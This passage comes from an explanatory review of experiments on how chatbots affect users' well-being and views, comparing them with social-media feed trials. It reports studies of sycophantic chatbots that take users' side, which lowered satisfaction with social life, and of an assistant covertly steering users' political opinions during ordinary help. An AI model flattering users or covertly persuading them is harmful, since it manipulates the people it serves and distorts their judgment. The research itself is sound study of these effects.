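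The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health over the month. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of ±0.05. The effect on social health, including loneliness, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit or harm.

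The topic mattered a little more. People who discussed personal and emotional subjects ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed politics. This may be because discussing politics helped. Compared with a group who used the chatbot only once, those who discussed politics for a month improved by 0.09 SD, while those who discussed emotional subjects did not change detectably. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of use.

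As in the persuasion trials, personal data made little difference. Letting the model remember earlier conversations did not make it more enjoyable or affect people's health, although they saw it as slightly more of a friend. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Tailored to you*, a five-day study of 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it more than personalization did. But personalization did affect how they sought advice and how much they shared about themselves.

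### Sycophancy and satisfaction with other people

A chatbot that always takes people's side could also change what they expect from friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that tested this with 3,075 Americans. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic one then expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (0.18 SD), and felt less need to talk about the problem further (0.26 SD).

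Another study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. At the end, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They were also nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

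Several possible harms did not appear. The sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt about as well understood by them, and showed no less intellectual humility. A separate study of 1,099 people found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more. The difference in satisfaction is therefore a small change in how people judged their social lives, with no detectable change in how much they socialized. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

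The sycophantic chatbot did not affect emotional well-being differently from the other two. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this result agrees with other trials of similar length, including Kirk and colleagues' and a 2025 study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but this may be because unhappy people turn to chatbots more.

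When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. This seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants liked extra sycophancy slightly less. One likely reason is that Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering chatbot with a more flattering one. People may want some validation without wanting ever more of it. They may also want more validation for personal problems than for decisions about money.

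### Feeds and conversations side by side

The table compares the persuasion trials with three of the experiments on feeds.

| Trial | Change in views | Exposure | Who chose the exposure | What the system aimed at | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues: less like-minded content on Facebook | None detected; effects of 0.12 SD or more ruled out | Three months of normal use | Users, within a feed the researchers altered | Engagement, with like-minded sources moved down | No effect to follow up |
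| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer or more hostile posts on X | 2.1 to 2.5 degrees out of 100 | One week of normal use | Users, within a feed the researchers altered | Engagement, with hostile posts moved or added | Unknown beyond the survey after the trial |
| Gauthier and colleagues: X's algorithm switched on | 0.12 SD | Seven weeks of normal use | Users, within a feed the researchers assigned | Engagement | Unknown |
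| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 points out of 100 | 9 minutes | Researchers | Persuasion | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues | 2.3 to 3.9 points in the US; about three times as much in Canada and Poland | One short conversation | Researchers | Persuasion | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 13.9 points | 14 minutes | Researchers | Persuasion | About 15% after 5–10 months |
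| Velez and colleagues: open conversation | 0.36 SD | One conversation | Researchers | Persuasion | Unknown |
| Velez and colleagues: hidden persuasion | 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of use, with a few brief mentions | Participants, paid to chat | Ordinary help, plus hidden persuasion | Unknown |

The studies report effects in different units, but the basic income experiment allows a rough conversion. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points out of 100, close to the British results. That shift was 0.36 SD, so one SD was about 34 points. If political views in the X trial had a similar spread, its effect of 0.12 SD would be about 4 points. One open conversation had about three times the measured effect of seven weeks with X's algorithm.

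That ratio exaggerates the difference, partly because the chatbot trials measured opinions on the exact subject the chatbot had just argued about, while Gauthier and colleagues combined views on many subjects. If a conversation moves one opinion by 12 points and leaves nine others unchanged, the average of the ten moves by only 1.2 points.

The chatbot and feed trials also used different comparison groups. Control groups in the chatbot trials heard no arguments on the subject, but comparison groups in the feed trials were still using the platform. The feed trials therefore measured the effect of one way of ordering posts relative to another, which leaves out most of what a feed's content might do.

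The chatbot research and feeds also differ in how much attention people give to political arguments. The researchers paid people to read a chatbot's arguments and reply to them. Feeds mix politics with everything else, and users can scroll past a political post in a second.

Most of the chatbot results also come from just after the conversation, when the effect is largest. The 1.9 points that remained after five to ten months would be about 0.06 SD by the same conversion, or half the X effect. But Gauthier and colleagues measured the X effect while people were still using the feed, and it might also have faded if they had stopped.

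### Whether the effects would survive ordinary life

These results could mean that conversation already influences people more than any recommender system studied so far. No feed trial has found an effect on attitudes close to 0.36 SD, and conversations produce one in minutes. They can correct people's beliefs as well as mislead them. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which talking to AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD, but other researchers have used chatbots to make people believe such theories.

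The other reading is that these effects will be smaller outside the laboratory, because few people will choose to have the conversation, and those who do will also hear competing messages. The evidence for low take-up is now fairly strong, at least for hidden persuasion by a general assistant, but the evidence about competing messages is weaker. Vargiu and Nai point out that people in real campaigns hear many opposing messages, but none of these trials had two chatbots argue against each other. If two campaigns reached the same voters with equally good chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out. They would not cancel out if only one side had the best model, or if the company running a popular assistant took a side.

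Take-up matters because the effect on a population is roughly the effect of a conversation times the share of people who have one. Suppose 5% of voters had an open conversation just before a referendum on basic income, with the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured. The result would move by about one percentage point (0.05 × 21). If the conversations took place months earlier and only 15% of the effect lasted, the result would move by less than 0.2 points.

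Attachment could make people easier to persuade by bringing them back to the same chatbot every day, but so far there is little evidence that it does. In the basic income experiment, participants' trust in the assistant rose during the first four weeks, but eight weeks of hidden persuasion had very little effect.

The second reading fits the evidence better for an assistant that people open to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet. The first may fit when people want to discuss politics, or when the persuader can start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Nobody pays those voters to reply, so the campaigns' influence will depend heavily on how many answer and how long they keep talking.
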